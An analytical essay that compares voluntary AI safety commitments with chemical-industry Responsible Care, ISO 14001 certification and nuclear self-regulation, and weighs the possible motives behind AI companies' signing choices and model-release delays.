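The American chemical industry tried to solve a similar problem in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that these codes emerge in industries that people think can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe, and many people would say the same of AI.

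The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no compulsory outside checks. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the programme but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published by King and Lenox in 2000, is the best-known study of the programme. They used a federal register of toxic emissions covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of the same size in the same industry.

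Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, which makes sense because they had the most reputation to lose, but so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The researchers were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

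Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using factors that influenced whether a company joined but shouldn't have directly affected a plant's pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. The exact number deserves some caution, because an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution relative to plant size and found increases of 7–9%, and only in some calculations. No version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

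The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants.

A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, AI companies will probably follow through best on measures that protect themselves. They are much more welcoming of reports about security holes that threaten their own data than of reports about harmful outputs. The low White House scores for protecting model weights don't necessarily contradict this, because they measured what companies disclosed, not how well they protected the weights.

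The programme may also have improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. In the example of the two rivals, this would be like signing and collecting the 2 without spending the 10.

Outside checks didn't clearly fix the problem. The industry responded to critics by replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, all members needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification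 on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but they suggest that audits alone may not solve the problem.

Much of this applies to AI. The Seoul commitments and Responsible Care both let companies set their own limits, and neither began with compulsory outside checks. But while heavy polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, AI companies with poor safety records don't seem to have used the White House commitments as cover in the same way. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which got failing grades on safety in 2026, never signed them.

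Another difference is that the chemical studies relied on public data about each factory's emissions. No comparable register exists for the harm that AI models cause or nearly cause, so researchers mostly have to count documents.

The nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged that American nuclear operators had greatly reduced the risk of accidents through their own association. The industry had few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the association could report a bad plant to a regulator with the power to act. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely, and outside the EU no regulator has comparable power over them.

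### An audited standard: ISO 14001

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. A facility that wants certification must review its practices, plan how to correct problems and decide who is responsible. Outside auditors then check the facility every year, but it doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules.

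In 2005, Potoski and Prakash published a study of whether the standard improved compliance with the law. They looked at 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They first modelled which facilities would join, using factors such as their earlier compliance, emissions, size and inspections. They then estimated how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of the rules. Certification reduced that time by about 25 days a year.

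Most of the reported effect depends on the study's statistical adjustments. In the simple averages, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. The adjustments may well be right, since facilities with mixed records were the most likely to join. Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that certified facilities also pollute less on average. Other researchers still dispute how much the standard achieves.

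Potoski and Prakash suspect that the audits made the difference, because they stop members from joining and then doing nothing. They didn't test this directly, and the results from Responsible Care after 2005 count against their explanation. ISO 14001 may have worked better because its members were trying to comply with existing laws. A manager who didn't know about a rule could learn about it from the review, and an inspector could still punish anyone who ignored the rule.

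The law also seems to have encouraged facilities to join. Facilities were more likely to get certified if inspectors visited them more often or if their state had stricter rules on hazardous air pollution. Those with better-educated neighbours were also more likely to get certified, perhaps because the neighbours knew what the certificate meant.

Consumers seem to have mattered less. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three plant managers, and only one described certification as a signal to consumers. Another doubted that consumers recognised it but thought suppliers did. All nine regulators they interviewed saw it as a sign of some commitment. If AI is similar, audits will impress governments and business customers more than people who use a free chatbot.

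Certification was also affordable. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, although a federal official put the cost at about $1 million for large ones. A leading AI developer could easily pay that, and would have more to lose from what the auditor found and from any delay to its next model.

The closest parallels in AI are the EU code of practice and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, since both have a law behind them. The 2026 White House accord has auditors but no law. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, suggests that auditors alone may not be enough. In it, Andrew King says that successful programmes have impartial checks and also use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

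### What AI companies reveal about their motives

Companies' public reasons are weak evidence of their motives, because a company that signed a commitment for publicity is unlikely to say so. Meta refused to sign the EU code and xAI refused most of it, and both said that the rules would hold back innovation. That may be true, but a company worried about copyright lawsuits would give the same reason.

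Documents for a share sale are more useful than a company's other public warnings. *The State of AI* points out that warnings about catastrophe long helped Anthropic stand out from its rivals, but that it can be liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Still, an expert told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are normal in these documents, so a risk's presence on the list doesn't show how much it influences the company's decisions.

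*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, Reuters, 2026) describes an earlier draft of the filing, in which Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Anthropic said the returns on its safety spending were unclear, but it believed "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. If the company with perhaps the strongest reputation for safety can't tell whether safety pays, customers are probably not the main reason for its most burdensome measures.

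The remark about limited funds is less convincing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Computing power and time seem scarcer than cash. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work.

Anthropic also wrote a lot about competition in the filing. It warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This turned out to be a little too strong, because a month later Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed a training run.

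A company can also lose business because of its reputation for safety. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation might lead to investigations and worse treatment in government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cited Politico. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its tools be used in some offensive operations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might also value the shares less because Anthropic is legally required to balance their interests with the public's. So the 2 in the example could be negative for some audiences.

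Some evidence suggests that staff influence these choices. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and has since left. Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. One former employee can't speak for thousands, but the account supports both the view that the reputation helped with hiring and the view that competition weakened the work that had earned it.

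Beliefs about risk vary widely, and some people at Anthropic take the danger very seriously. Wang and Soni reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anyone who believes that should be willing to give up a lot for even a modest reduction in the risk. But Hubinger and other staff with such beliefs still have to persuade the people who run the company.

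Lobbying is harder to interpret. According to AI Central, OpenAI opposed safety bills in California until it reversed its position in September 2026. A company that wanted voluntary promises to replace a law would make the promises while opposing the law. The reversal suggests either that OpenAI changed its mind or that it no longer expected to stop the bills.

AI Central argues that the large developers now want regulation because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. But a company worried about bearing safety costs that its competitors avoid would also want a law, since a law would impose the same costs on them. The details of the laws that companies support could help distinguish these motives. A company that wanted to drive out small rivals would oppose exemptions for them, while one mainly worried about other large developers would have little reason to.

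Internal documents would be better evidence than public positions. Givel used previously confidential papers from the chemical industry's trade association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually make similar papers public.

### Two awkward facts

A good explanation should also account for why xAI signed the most demanding chapter of the EU code but refused the other two, and why some companies delayed models when nothing required them to.

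| Explanation | xAI's choice of chapter | Delays without a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sign what they already do | Fits partly: xAI was about to publish a safety framework | Fits badly: a delay changes what a company does |
| They avoid burdens that rivals might skip | Fits only if xAI expected the safety chapter to require little | Fits badly, unless the company is ahead |
| They prepare for law or try to forestall it | Explains why xAI signed something, but not why it chose that chapter | Fits some delays in late 2026, but not Anthropic's in February |
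| They follow customers, investors and staff | Fits weakly | Fits partly |
| Their leaders differ in their beliefs about risk | Fits the choice, but not what xAI did next | Fits best |

Elon Musk's public statements fit the belief explanation better than xAI's conduct does. Musk, who leads the company, has warned about the dangers of AI for years, and a person with those worries might well accept safety rules while resenting rules on copyright and paperwork. But a year later xAI still had no procedure for stopping a release when a model crossed a threshold. A leader who signed out of fear of dangerous AI should have wanted that procedure first.

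A combination of the other explanations fits xAI better. The safety chapter let xAI set its own limits, and nobody could fine it for the first year, whereas the other two chapters carried legal risks over its training data. That would make the safety chapter easier to sign, though only for a company that didn't plan to do everything in it. Google and OpenAI signed all three chapters despite similar risks, so this explanation works only if their leaders and xAI's also disagreed about what was worth fighting over.

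OpenAI's own framework helps explain its pauses in the summer of 2026, because it required safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic's delays are harder to explain. Its policy didn't clearly require it to withhold Mythos from February to June 2026, nor does existing practice account for the decision, and a company that cared only about competition would have released the model.

Pressure from investors and customers might partly explain why Anthropic delayed new models. The company was preparing to sell shares, and an accident with a new model would have come at a terrible time. But its revenue depends on new models, as it told investors, so months without one were expensive. The threat of regulation better explains the delay it announced in November, when the Federal Trade Commission was already demanding testimony from its executives, than the one that began in February.

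The beliefs of Anthropic's leaders are therefore the most likely reason it delayed at all. Competition probably had more influence on how long the delays lasted. A company with a lead of several months can wait without falling behind, so it loses less by waiting than a company level with its rivals. Anthropic released Mythos after using up much of its lead, and its later delay of at least six weeks was shorter than the few months that usually separate American developers.

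This explanation is easy to overuse because outsiders mostly infer what leaders believe from what they do. Statements made before a decision are a fairer test of belief. Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, and Anthropic announced its delayed training run in November. If Anthropic still waits after a rival pulls well ahead, that will be much stronger evidence of belief than a delay that doesn't leave it far behind.
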